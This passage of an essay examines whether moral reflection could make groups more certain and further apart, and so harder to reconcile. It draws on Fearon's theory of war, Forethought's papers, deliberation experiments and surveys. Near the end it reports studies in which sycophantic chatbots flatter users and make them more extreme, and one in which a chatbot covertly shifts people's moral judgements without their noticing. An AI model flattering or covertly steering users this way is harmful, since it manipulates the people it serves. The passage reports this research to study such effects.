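If both states in Fearon's example were sure they would win, each would value war at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy them both. Mutual optimism is a popular explanation of war, but Fearon thinks it is incomplete. Two rational people with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so rational states can disagree about their chances only if each knows something the other doesn't. They could then avoid a war by sharing what they know, so he concludes that we need to explain why they don't share it.

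The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 suggests that opponents may fight when one side can't convincingly or safely reveal what it knows. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan might have lost its advantage by explaining how it planned to win.

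In Fearon's example, both sides always have something to gain from a settlement if they agree about the odds, whether these are 50 percent or 99 percent. Learning who is stronger can therefore remove an obstacle to peace. But it may also make a deal less valuable to governments that dislike risk, just as the deal between the United States and China was most valuable when neither knew which of them would come out ahead.

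States may also misjudge each other's willingness to fight, and moral certainty matters more here. Suppose that A and B have equal chances of winning a war that would cost each of them 8 points, and that they can settle only by dividing the territory. If B's credence in its own view is 0.6, it has so little to gain from winning that it will accept 10 percent of the territory. If its credence is 0.95, it will fight unless it gets at least 41 percent.

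A has a credence of 0.95 in its own view but can't tell whether B would accept an offer of 10 percent or fight. If A offers 41 percent, B will accept either way, and A will be 53 points better off than if it had lost. If A offers 10 percent, it will be 81 points better off if B accepts, but only 37 if B fights. When both kinds of opponent are equally likely, the low offer leaves A 59 points better off on average, compared with 53 for the high offer, so A makes the low offer despite an even chance of war.

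A would avoid the war if it knew B's credence, whether that was 0.6 or 0.95. The danger in this example comes from hidden differences in certainty, so it might be greatest while some groups have finished reflecting and others haven't. The example also shows that a group can get a worse deal when others know it has doubts, because B gets only a tenth of the territory if it admits its doubts. Every group therefore has a reason to claim certainty, which gives others little reason to believe such claims.

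In July 1914, Germany's leaders had to judge whether Russia's warnings were serious. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had predicted three days earlier that there would be "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and such warnings had little effect. As Fearon explains, a warning is convincing only if a less determined state wouldn't want to give it. Mobilising troops can be convincing, but only because it creates a real risk of war.

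Inspections could help with hidden weapons. Forethought's 2026 paper on early agreements suggests that advanced AI could check whether a state is complying with a deal without revealing its military secrets. A similar check might let a state prove how strong it is. Proving that a group really holds a moral conviction seems harder, though a public record of how the group reached its views would be some evidence.

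### Promises that nobody can enforce

States that know everything about each other may still fight if they can't trust each other to keep a deal. Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can convincingly promise not to shoot.

Repeated dealing could keep the two foundations honest, but it doesn't help the gunslingers, because a man who has been killed can't punish the other for shooting him.

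States are in a similar position when attacking first is a large advantage. Let p₁ be a side's chance of winning if it attacks first and p₂ its chance if the other side does. By Fearon's reasoning, no division of the territory is safe if p₁ − p₂ is greater than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the difference in value between winning and losing, because at least one side will always do better by attacking. Suppose the side that attacks first has a 60 percent chance of winning, so p₁ − p₂ is 20 percentage points. If war costs each side 8 points of value, the combined costs are 80 percent of the difference in value at a credence of 0.6, and peace is safe. At a credence of 0.95, they are only 18 percent, and no division is safe.

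A good hybrid could still prevent a fight. At 0.95, attacking first is worth 51 points to either side, while the hybrid is worth 60. Moral trade can therefore make peace easier to keep as well as more pleasant, provided the two sides still want things they can combine.

Fearon doubts that large first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. He thinks preventive war is more common, in which a declining state attacks because it expects to be weak later. Suppose B has a 35 percent chance of winning today but will have only a 5 percent chance next year, when A could take the whole territory without a fight. A would like to promise B a fair share, but would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger. If B's credence in its own view is 0.6, it would expect to gain 7 points by attacking today and lose 8 from the fighting, so it stays at peace. At 0.95, the expected gain is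 31.5 points, so it attacks.

B fears the peace it will have to accept later, as Fearon says of declining states generally, and need not fear that A will attack it. He adds that a rising state may prevent the war by giving away some of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, for example, states that gained territory sometimes compensated their rivals. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a race for advanced AI and concludes that commitment problems in particular add to the risk of a pre-emptive war.

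Fearon also considers disputes in which the parties seem to have nothing to divide, such as abortion or which prince should sit on the Spanish throne. Moral certainty could turn many more issues into disputes of this kind, especially if people come to treat them as sacred values. Fearon argues that the parties can usually add money or other issues to the bargain, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia families have reportedly done to share out construction contracts. In principle, even two camps that each demand total victory could toss a coin instead of fighting a war.

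The loser of the coin toss may still decide to fight. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible issues should be seen as commitment problems, not as a separate cause of war. If so, some people who can't compromise on the substance of a dispute could still agree on a procedure for settling it, as long as something makes them accept the result.

### What could make a deal hold

Forethought's 2026 paper suggests ways for two great powers to keep an agreement to share resources. They could grow at the same rate, so that neither became strong enough to take everything. If one grew too fast, the other could retaliate while it still could. This would replace a single gamble with a series of small steps, so the powers could again deal with each other repeatedly. It works only if each side can see what the other is doing, no single violation can be decisive, and both sides care enough about future cooperation.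 The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union followed roughly this pattern. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty even limited defences, so that both countries would remain vulnerable. But a state might secretly build a technology that upsets the balance.

Repeated dealing can also fail because both sides care a lot about the future. *International Trade and Stable Resolutions of Resource Disputes* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2023) models two countries that have to keep arming for as long as their dispute continues, while the winner of a war never has to arm again. Suppose that they share 100 units of resources a year and that each spends 20 on weapons. In peacetime, each has 30 left. If they fight after arming this year, and the war destroys 40 percent of what remains, each expects 18 this year (an even chance of winning 36). In every later year, each expects 50 (an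 even chance of having all 100). Compared with peace, each expects to lose 12 units this year and gain 20 in every later year, so patient countries will prefer war.

Trade can reverse this result. If trading in peacetime gave each country the equivalent of 50 units a year instead of 30, neither would expect to gain from a war. Garfinkel and Syropoulos find more generally that large gains from trade help keep the peace, as does the prospect of a very destructive war. By analogy, groups with sharpened views might be less likely to fight if each could offer the other something valuable every year. A moral trade completed all at once would give them no such reason to keep the peace afterwards.

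The powers could also sign a shorter-term agreement and renegotiate it later. According to Forethought, this would protect them from committing too early to terms they might regret, and a provision for review after 30 years may have helped make the 1959 Antarctic Treaty possible. But two powers that expected to renegotiate might race to be the stronger one by then. If one became much stronger, it would demand terms that reflected its strength, and most of the benefit of an early agreement would disappear.

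A sheriff would solve the gunslingers' problem, and Forethought discusses how two powers might create one. They could jointly build an impartial military force, strong enough to punish either of them and controlled by AI systems bound to enforce the deal. In the past, any world police force strong enough to do its job would also have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture. But Forethought thinks people could in principle make the motives of jointly designed AI systems easy to check and hard to tamper with. Two groups that had become more certain of their moral views would still have to agree on what the systems should enforce.

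Opposing groups could instead become so dependent on each other that they wouldn't consider fighting. Members of the European Union have partly done this by merging their trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies. Merging is probably easier before groups become more certain of their moral views, since a group that sees its neighbours as accomplices in a great wrong may not want to share institutions with them.

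Each power could also use AI to bind itself. It could hand some decisions to a system that would retaliate against violations even when retaliation was no longer useful, as the Soviet "Dead Hand" system was meant to do after a nuclear attack. Forethought imagines a less crude version that would respond proportionately to small violations. A state could even give an AI system the power to damage the state's own assets if the state broke the agreement. The other side would still have to verify that the system worked as described, and leaders might find the idea too strange to trust. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination of these methods could work.

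### Threats

A device that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. Forethought's 2025 essay gives the example of Bob, who cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Bob loses the resources if he gives in, and if he refuses and she carries out the threat, the world becomes much worse by his values. Either way, he would probably prefer that Alice had never existed, whereas an ordinary trading partner would have made him better off.

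Even a few executed threats, meaning threats that someone carries out, could cancel very large gains from trade. Suppose two groups with linear views share 100 galaxies, and a galaxy that holds the ideal of Bob's group is worth 1 point to that group. If the groups split the galaxies evenly, Bob's group gets 50 points. If they instead fill every galaxy with a hybrid that is 90 percent as good on both views, as in the earlier example of bliss and wisdom, it gets 90. Now suppose a galaxy full of what Bob hates most is 100 times as bad as his ideal galaxy is good. Executed threats that used less than half of one galaxy would wipe out the whole gain, and threats that used a whole galaxy would leave Bob's group with a future worse than nothing.

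Forethought gives several reasons why bad outcomes might weigh so heavily. Some moral views give more weight to suffering than to happiness. Others hold that there is a limit to how good the future can be but no comparable limit to how bad it can be, and that extra good things can't make up for the bad ones. Terrible things may also take far fewer resources to produce than equally good things. If none of this is true, a small number of executed threats would do only limited damage, though threats could still transfer resources to whoever is most willing to make them. Forethought suspects that people with the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats.

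Moral doubt restrains people like Alice. Suppose carrying out her threat would do 100 points of harm if animals matter. With a credence of 0.4 that they do, she expects to do 40 points of harm. If reflection lowers her credence to 0.05, she expects to do only 5. Meanwhile, Bob's credence might rise from 0.6 to 0.95, increasing his expected loss from 60 points to 95. Greater confidence on both sides would therefore make Bob somewhat easier to extort and leave Alice with far fewer scruples about extorting him.

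Executed threats are as puzzling as wars, because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. Threats can be carried out for reasons similar to those that lead to war. Alice may not know how stubborn Bob is, or she may want a reputation for keeping her word. Bob may refuse to give in to discourage others from threatening him. Fearon makes a similar point about small nations that fight losing wars against large ones to show that they are hard to subjugate.

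Forethought concludes that trying hard to prevent executed threats is worthwhile, even if it requires considerable sacrifice. It doubts that every group would agree to a law against such threats, or that the law would be stable. A group that expected to gain from extortion would have a reason to oppose the law. There is also little public research on the problem, partly because people fear that writing about threats will encourage them.

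### Different ideas of a fair deal

Two sides that want to settle may still disagree about which settlement is fair. Suppose they must choose between two deals and will get nothing if they can't agree. The first deal gives one side 10 points and the other 4, and the second gives them 5 and 6. Someone who wants the largest total will choose the first deal, because 14 is more than 11. Someone who wants the worse-off side to do as well as possible will choose the second, because 5 is more than 4. Both principles are impartial, and each side can sincerely believe that the other is being unreasonable.

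In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) tested this problem on simple AI agents. They trained the agents separately and then had them play games together, as two companies might train negotiating systems that meet only after deployment. The agents usually cooperated when a game had one obvious way to do so. When a game had several ways to cooperate, which favoured different players, agents trained on the same principle of fairness did slightly worse together than agents trained as a pair, and agents trained on different principles did much worse.

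The agents knew each other's payoffs, so hidden information of the kind Fearon describes did not cause these failures. In one game, an agent punished its partner for cheating when the partner was trying to be fair. People with sharpened views could easily make the same mistake. If Victoria is certain that only an equal split is fair, she may see any other proposal from Paul as an attempt to exploit her.

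Stastny and colleagues then gave the agents a set of acceptable principles instead of just one. When an agent noticed that its partner was following a different principle, it picked again from its own set before considering punishment. This greatly improved cooperation, and in one game the agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no principle in common. The games were small, and the researchers chose the principles in advance, so we can infer little about how people would behave. But the result does suggest that two groups can make a deal without agreeing about ethics, as long as they both accept at least one common principle of fairness.

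Moral doubt would probably make such an overlap more likely, since someone who is unsure what fairness requires can accept several answers. Groups could also agree on a principle before they know which one will favour them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* makes the related suggestion that AI developers might avoid bargaining failures between their systems by agreeing to build a joint system.

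However, flexibility also makes an agent easier to exploit. An agent that accepted two principles ended up following whichever one its inflexible partner insisted on. Stastny and colleagues think the trade-off between reaching agreement and resisting exploitation is unavoidable. A group certain that only one division is fair therefore has an advantage over a group that can accept several, but if it meets a group just as certain of a different division, both may end up with nothing.

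## Does moral reflection make people more certain and further apart?

Most of the examples so far have assumed that reflection leaves Victoria nearly certain that animals matter and Paul nearly certain that they don't. It could easily do something else. If she starts with a credence of 0.6 that animals matter and he starts with 0.4, there are four broad possibilities:

| | Closer together | Further apart |
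|---|---|---|
| More certain | Both reach 0.99 | Victoria reaches 0.99 and Paul reaches 0.01 |
| Less certain | Both settle at 0.5 | Each is torn between several new theories, but all of hers favour animals and none of his do |

The worry depends on the top right-hand outcome, since the friends no longer disagree in either of the left-hand ones. The bottom right-hand outcome can't arise on a single yes-or-no question, because two people whose credences are both near 0.5 are also near each other. It requires several moral theories, and it is hardly more reassuring than the top right-hand one, because Victoria's doubts don't help Paul if all the theories she finds plausible favour a ban.

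If two people lean opposite ways on a single question and each grows more certain of their current view, they must also grow further apart. They can both become more certain and move closer together only if one of them changes sides. Whether reflection pushes people apart therefore depends largely on how often it changes their minds, which in turn depends on whether they agree about what counts as a good argument.

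Suppose Victoria and Paul examine an argument that they both consider four times as likely to hold up if animals matter as if they don't, and it holds up. Her odds that animals matter go from 3:2 to 6:1, a credence of about 0.86. His go from 2:3 to 8:3, or about 0.73, so he now thinks animals probably matter too. A second argument of the same strength raises their credences to 0.96 and 0.91.

But Paul might treat such arguments as evidence that animals don't matter. When they hear that a pig suffers as much as a toddler, Victoria may conclude that pigs matter, while Paul concludes that suffering can't be what makes toddlers matter. If he considers each argument four times as likely to hold up if animals *don't* matter, then after hearing the same two arguments, his probability that animals matter falls to 0.04 while Victoria's again rises to 0.96, even though neither has made an arithmetic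 mistake.

### Why careful people might end up far apart

Forethought's 2025 essay makes the fullest case that people would diverge. It argues that people with very different moral views all want more health, wealth and autonomy because these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so their agreement doesn't show that they share the same basic values. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure malaria. Once they have cured every disease and can shape lives however they like, the first may want a world of undifferentiated bliss in which people hardly have preferences, while the second may think those lives worse than ordinary ones.

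Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. People with unusual moral views meet disapproval and find it harder to trade and cooperate with others. The Mormon Church used to endorse polygamy. Under heavy pressure from the US government, its president reported a revelation against the practice in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. This example is slight evidence against Forethought's argument, because it shows that outward conformity can turn into sincere and lasting agreement even without reflection.

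Forethought's third point compares people who reflect to walkers who are still close together only because they haven't gone far. The essay treats reflection as at least partly a random walk. In a simple model, how far apart the walkers end up depends on whether something also pulls them, and where. If two people start from the same place and each takes equal steps in random directions, the typical distance between them after *n* steps is √(2*n*) steps, or about 14 after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. If both also drift 1 percent of the way towards the same fixed point before each step, the typical distance levels off at about 10 steps. If they drift towards different points that are far apart, they end up about as far apart as those points.

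So an argument for divergence has to show that little pulls people towards the same view. Forethought considers this question separately for moral realism and anti-realism.

Forethought thinks people are more likely to agree about ethics if there is a moral truth, but doubts that they would act on that truth. The true view might strike nearly everyone as weird or even alien. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people, they may avoid learning anything that would make them act against their own interests, much as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity. If belief doesn't motivate, everyone may accept the truth and ignore it. In that second case people can still fight, but out of self-interest, so the worry about moral certainty doesn't really apply.

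If there is no moral truth, Forethought sees little reason for people's idealised selves to agree, because ethics has many "free parameters", meaning questions that accurate facts and consistent reasoning leave open. The two hedonists who disagreed about the best possible experience could still disagree even if both thought minds were a kind of computation. People with other moral views have more to settle, such as which things other than welfare are valuable and how to trade them off. The method of reflection has free parameters too. People must decide how much weight to give their intuitions compared with simple theories, and how far they are willing to move from their present views. They must also decide which arguments to find persuasive, and Victoria and Paul disagreed about the pig because they were persuaded by different arguments.

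Technology could push people's moral views further apart. Some people might stay human while others redesign their minds, and people might rely on AI advisers with different training and personalities.

How worrying this is depends on how far apart people would end up. Forethought asks whether people would agree closely enough to bring about a nearly ideal future, which it considers a very narrow target. Two utilitarians who disagree about the best possible experience would miss that target, but both would still want to prevent torture, and they seem unlikely to go to war unless they are competing for every galaxy. Billions of separate random walks would also produce many scattered views rather than two hostile blocs, and on the theory of conflict discussed earlier, many small camps fight less over a public prize than two large ones. Blocs are more likely to form if people reflect in groups.

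### What could bring them together

Reflection should at least remove the disagreements that come from mistakes about facts or logic. For instance, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Forethought expects advanced AI to help with this, and imagines each person running billions of simulated reflections from different starting points, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years.

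Some of the remaining disagreement may exist because ethics is too hard for us. Forethought quotes Bostrom's suggestion in *Superintelligence* that our most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs, just barely able to do it at all. If he is right, the lack of consensus so far is weak evidence about what better thinkers would conclude. And if there is a moral truth, the arguments for it are presumably better than those for its rivals, so people who had heard them all would feel a pull toward it.

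People who expect convergence can also point to history, since attitudes to slavery, democracy and women's rights have improved in much of the world. Forethought offers other explanations. Liberal values may have spread because of who industrialised first and who won the major wars, or because they suited industrial economies. In the second case, they could lose their advantage once human labour no longer has economic value. Even if people were learning, the process they learned through could stop working. Many victims of past injustices organised and argued for themselves, which chickens and people who don't exist yet can't do.

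Good advice also helps only people who want it. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry out their plans rather than whether the plans are misguided. People could treat AI advisers the same way, asking what their religion requires of them but never whether it is true. Others may not care what their wiser selves would think. Someone buying her partner a birthday present might suspect that after countless years of reflection she would see no reason to favour her partner over a stranger, but she would probably buy the present anyway.

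If people refuse to reflect, or ignore the results, there is good reason to doubt that they will converge. But reflection can't make them more certain either, which weakens the worry that it threatens compromise.

### Would they also become surer?

Forethought's argument is about how far apart people's views would be, and it does little to show that people would become more confident in them. If reflection is like a random walk, a person has no special reason to trust the view she reaches, since she would have reached a different one if a few early steps had gone differently. The claim that reflection reduces doubt therefore needs a separate argument.

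Suppose Victoria, whose credence that animals matter is 0.6, examines an argument that has an 80 percent chance of holding up if they do and a 20 percent chance if they don't. If it holds up, her credence rises to 0.86. If it fails, her credence falls to 0.27, so she is now 73 percent sure that animals don't matter. She doesn't know in advance which will happen, but either way she will be surer of the view she ends up favoring. On average she will be 80 percent sure of it, compared with 60 percent now.

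This calculation assumes that there is a right answer and that Victoria has already thought of it. Gloor (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension*, challenges the first assumption. For a moral realist, being morally uncertain means having an unclear view of moral reality. Gloor asks how Victoria can be confident that this reality exists if she can't see it clearly.

She might reply that she can be sure there is a big grey animal behind a bush without knowing whether it is an elephant or a rhino. Gloor thinks the comparison fails because moral philosophy, unlike chemistry and mathematics, has no accepted methods for deciding what counts as knowledge, so the blurred shape she sees may be all there is. She might also point out that some moral claims are obvious, such as that torturing innocent children is wrong. Gloor agrees, but such claims don't settle the questions that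 divide thoughtful people, such as how to compare futures with different numbers of people in them. He would be persuaded only if sophisticated thinkers agreed on those questions under ideal conditions, which he doesn't expect. Parfit wrote in 1984 that it was "not irrational to have high hopes" of agreement, because non-religious ethics was at such an early stage. Gloor says these hopes have arguably not been fulfilled, though a few decades is a short time for such a young subject.

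Moral doubt still makes sense, but if Gloor is right, it usually comes with doubt about whether moral questions have correct answers. Victoria could therefore stop being uncertain without finding the correct answer, by deciding that there isn't one and making up her own mind.

Gloor develops this possibility in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. He calls a person's values under-defined if even all the facts about her don't single out one set of values as hers. Suppose Victoria could run her reflection many times, and became a confident utilitarian in some runs and a confident believer in animal rights in others. Her reflection would then be partly creating her values, not just discovering them. Gloor lists many choices that could affect the result, including whether she reflects alone or with friends, whether she enhances her own mind, and how a supposedly neutral AI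 adviser words its advice. He also suggests that if people no longer had to compete with each other while they reflected, their values might become less connected to what ordinarily motivates them, and perhaps more extreme.

Learning all this about herself might well shake Victoria's confidence, but Gloor doesn't think it has to. Two athletes can agree that "fitness" has no single meaning, and one can still train for marathons and the other for sprints. Convictions of this kind can survive almost any amount of disagreement. If Victoria doesn't think there is a single right answer that she and Paul are both looking for, she has no reason to treat his answer as evidence against hers. People who came to see ethics this way could be certain and far apart without having made any mistake that further reflection would correct. (They might still have a relativist's reasons to leave each other alone.)

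Victoria might instead find several views defensible and feel that choosing any of them would be arbitrary. Gloor argues that open-minded reflection won't reliably end unless a person commits to something. He thinks people differ in how soon they commit, partly because of temperament, such as how much they dislike open questions. Those who commit early also finish reflecting early, so if some decisions about the future can't wait, confident people may make them even if most people are still in doubt.

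The other assumption was that Victoria had already thought of the right answer. If reflection also uncovers new possibilities, it can make her less certain. Suppose she discovers three new theories that each seem as plausible to her as her favourite. Her credence in the favourite would then fall from 0.6 to about 0.21. Gloor thinks it reasonable to expect such discoveries, since intelligent and decent people in the past often failed to notice moral catastrophes around them, and we have probably not reached the limit of moral understanding either. People might therefore become less certain for a long time before they became more certain.

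### Forty years of surveys

Surveys have tracked how values change over decades, though nobody has observed a society reflect for centuries. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed the answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. They converted answers to 40 questions about values to a scale from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average, and measured how widely the averages were spread in each round of the survey.

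The spread increased for 27 of the 40 values. It rose by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 percent on euthanasia, and 42 percent on whether obedience is important in children. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan.

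Forethought cites the same survey as a sign that moral views are converging on liberal democratic values. The two findings can both be true, because the world as a whole can become more liberal while the gap between its regions widens. On the seven values that diverged most, Western countries became steadily more liberal while the averages for Asia and Africa stayed about the same.

Some details fit the fear of hostile blocs. Countries near each other became more alike while the world as a whole diverged, and countries whose citizens agreed more with each other tended to have values further from everyone else's. But the divergence slowed over time, and Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend towards more disagreement within countries.

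These data do not test the effects of reflection. Values can change because of wealth, religion, migration or politics, and people may adopt a value mainly to distinguish their country from its rivals. The researchers also measured what people valued, not how certain they were. But as Jackson and Medvedev conclude, globalisation and contact between groups are not enough on their own to make values converge, so anyone who expects reflection to produce convergence has to explain what it would add.

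### Who people reflect with

Experiments on group discussion come closer to reflection, although they last only hours or days. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie assembled 63 Colorado citizens in like-minded groups. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. They discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative.

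Sunstein proposed two causes for this kind of polarisation. People in a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for one side, and they compare themselves with the others and adjust their views to fit in. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, tested a format designed to counteract both. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The organisers assigned them at random to groups of about 13 and gave them briefing papers that experts with opposing views had checked. Moderators did not share their own opinions, and participants gave their final views in a confidential questionnaire. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions without taking part.

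Republicans and Democrats began the weekend deeply divided on 26 of the 47 proposals they discussed. By the end they had moved closer together on 22 of the 26, and on 19 the researchers counted the change as statistically significant. For example, on a scale from 0 to 10, average Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 7.05 to 4.72. Democratic support also fell, from 3.30 to 2.39, so Democrats moved towards the extreme even as the gap between the parties shrank. Each party also rated the other 13 or 14 points more warmly on a "feeling thermometer".

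The two experiments differed in too many ways for a clean comparison, but together they suggest that the effect of reflection depends heavily on who people reflect with. If Victoria reflected with other vegetarians and Paul with other contractualists, each group would probably become more extreme, and they would form the kind of blocs that separate random walks would not produce.

However, the Dallas weekend's effects on participants' policy views appear to have disappeared in the long term when compared with the control group, although the two groups still differed in how they voted. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined participants' answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The average score on immigration fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but was back up to 4.01 about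 ten months later.

This makes it hard to draw conclusions about long reflection from short experiments. The participants in Dallas went home to their usual friends and news, in the middle of a bitter election campaign. For people who reflected for decades, such discussion would be part of everyday life. Its effects might build up year after year, or they might stop once everyone had heard all the arguments, and a weekend is too short to show which. The discussions were also about policies, where new facts can easily change people's minds, and may not have changed their basic values. As with the value surveys, the results are about people's positions, not their confidence. Fishkin and colleagues point out that holding an extreme position isn't the same as holding it strongly.

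### Reflecting with a chatbot

Experiments with AI chatbots are even shorter, but several do measure confidence. They also resemble the future Forethought describes, in which people work out their values with AI advisers.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots, which agree with and validate their users, made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effects. Attitudes changed because the sycophantic chatbots presented one-sided facts, which is also one of Sunstein's two explanations for polarisation in like-minded groups. People considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

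Something similar happens in private quarrels. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* reports that people who talked to such chatbots also felt more certain they were right, which researchers attribute to the chatbots' tendency to leave out the other person's perspective.

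If everyone reflected with advisers like these, people would probably end up more certain and further apart (the top right-hand outcome). But ordinary chatbots may have a different effect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30. Some were moral, such as how much money to share with a stranger, or how much of a prize to take from a winner who might only have been lucky. Participants said which way they were leaning, and for some decisions they then talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before choosing.

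The chatbot was biased towards what the person already thought, and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported her leaning than if it opposed it. But the conversations still brought the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and the effect was not significantly different for moral decisions. People also became more confident that they had made the best decision, by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations. This is the top left-hand outcome, more certain and closer together. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 percent had expected the chatbot to push people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot gave people enough useful information to outweigh its flattery. When they told it to be more sycophantic, it brought people together less, but it didn't leave them further apart than having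 no chatbot.

This effect may be weaker for the beliefs that matter most, since few people have deep convictions about how to divide three dollars. Conlon and Schwardmann note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on people's attitudes when they tested standard chatbots on highly polarised political issues.

A chatbot can also be designed to push people's moral judgements in a particular direction. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to make their judgements stricter or more lenient. Their judgements shifted in the intended direction, and the shift was even larger two weeks later, whereas the effects of the Dallas weekend faded. The participants never noticed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The sample was small, but if the result holds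 up, people who began with similar values could end up far apart because they had different advisers.

It is unclear which advisers people would choose. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones, but Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants considered the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. Perhaps most people want an adviser who is on their side but still tells them things they hadn't thought of. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment was roughly like that, and it brought people closer together.

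## What has been measured about moral certainty and willingness to compromise?

The first premise of the worry is that doubt makes people more willing to tolerate, hedge and bargain. This is partly a claim about how people behave, so researchers can test it. Psychologists and political scientists have run many related studies, but most measured how extreme people's views were or how much they saw an issue as a moral one, and few measured how certain people were.

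Strong attitudes tend to be extreme, important, moralised and certain all at once, so these properties are easy to confuse. Suppose Victoria wants to get meat out of school canteens. Her view is extreme if she wants a total ban rather than one meatless day a week. It is important to her if she cares about it more than about most other issues. It is moralised if she sees it as a matter of right and wrong rather than, say, cost. She is certain if she thinks there is almost no chance she is mistaken. A person can have one of these properties without the others. Someone can be certain that the bus timetable is badly designed without thinking it a moral issue, or think abortion is a profoundly moral question and have no idea what the answer is.

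### Moral conviction

The psychologist Linda Skitka studies moral conviction, the sense that one's attitude rests on a basic distinction between right and wrong. To measure it, she typically asks people how much their position on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs, and how closely it is connected to their beliefs about fundamental right and wrong. They usually answer on a five-point scale.

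Skitka (2021) reviews this research and concludes that attitudes held with moral conviction differ psychologically from attitudes that are merely strong. People who hold them see them as objectively and universally true, and are influenced comparatively little by authorities and peers. They also tend to be less tolerant of those who disagree and to resist procedures for settling the disagreement. This resistance makes bargains that rely on a coin toss or an impartial judge harder to reach.

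Ryan (2017), in *No Compromise*, applied Skitka's questions to political compromise. He surveyed 217 students and 472 American workers from an online platform about five issues: Social Security, collective bargaining, stem cell research, same-sex marriage and troops in Afghanistan. For each issue, he measured how extreme, important, personally relevant and moralised each person's attitude was. Later in the survey, he described a plausible compromise on each issue and asked whether they supported it. He then compared each person's answers across the five issues, so the results can't simply reflect some people being more stubborn than others.

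Another study asked a nationally representative sample of 1,345 Americans about only one issue, Social Security. Ryan described two candidates who shared the respondent's view, one more willing to negotiate than the other, and asked how likely the respondent was to support each. The table gives the estimated change in support for the compromise, or for the more flexible candidate, between the lowest and highest scores on each feature, holding the other three constant. All figures are on a 100-point scale.

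| Feature of the attitude | Students, five compromises | Online workers, five compromises | National sample, two candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremity | −18.7 | −19.8 | −13.0 |
| Importance | −17.0 | −5.9 | −3.2 |
| Personal relevance | −0.4 | +0.9 | −2.4 |
| Moral conviction | −14.5 | −12.3 | −10.8 |

More extreme views and stronger moral conviction both predicted opposition to compromise in all three samples. The importance people placed on the issue clearly predicted it only among the students, and having a personal stake made no detectable difference. The effects of moral conviction were moderate, and they extended beyond issues like abortion to Social Security, which is mostly about money.

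Ryan also offered people in the national sample up to $4 in real money, but if they accepted, a group on the other side of the Social Security debate would get money too. If a respondent took the full $4, for example, the group would get $5. Sixty-five percent of people took nothing when the group was the Tea Party Patriots, and 44 percent took nothing when it was a progressive campaign committee. People with more moralised views were more likely to refuse, though the statistical evidence for this was borderline.

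In three experiments in *Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations* (2020), Delton, DeScioli and Ryan had participants bargain with each other over political policies, with real payoffs at stake. Those with stronger moral convictions tended to bargain more aggressively, which may help explain why deals are harder to reach on some issues than on others.

These studies don't show that moral conviction makes people unwilling to compromise. The researchers randomised some details of the tasks but not participants' convictions, so something else could cause both. For instance, joining a campaign group might make someone see an issue in moral terms and also teach her that compromise is betrayal. Ryan controlled for extremity, importance and relevance, but he didn't measure how sure people were that they were right. If people are usually more certain of their moralised attitudes, some of the apparent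 effect of moral conviction may be an effect of certainty, or vice versa.

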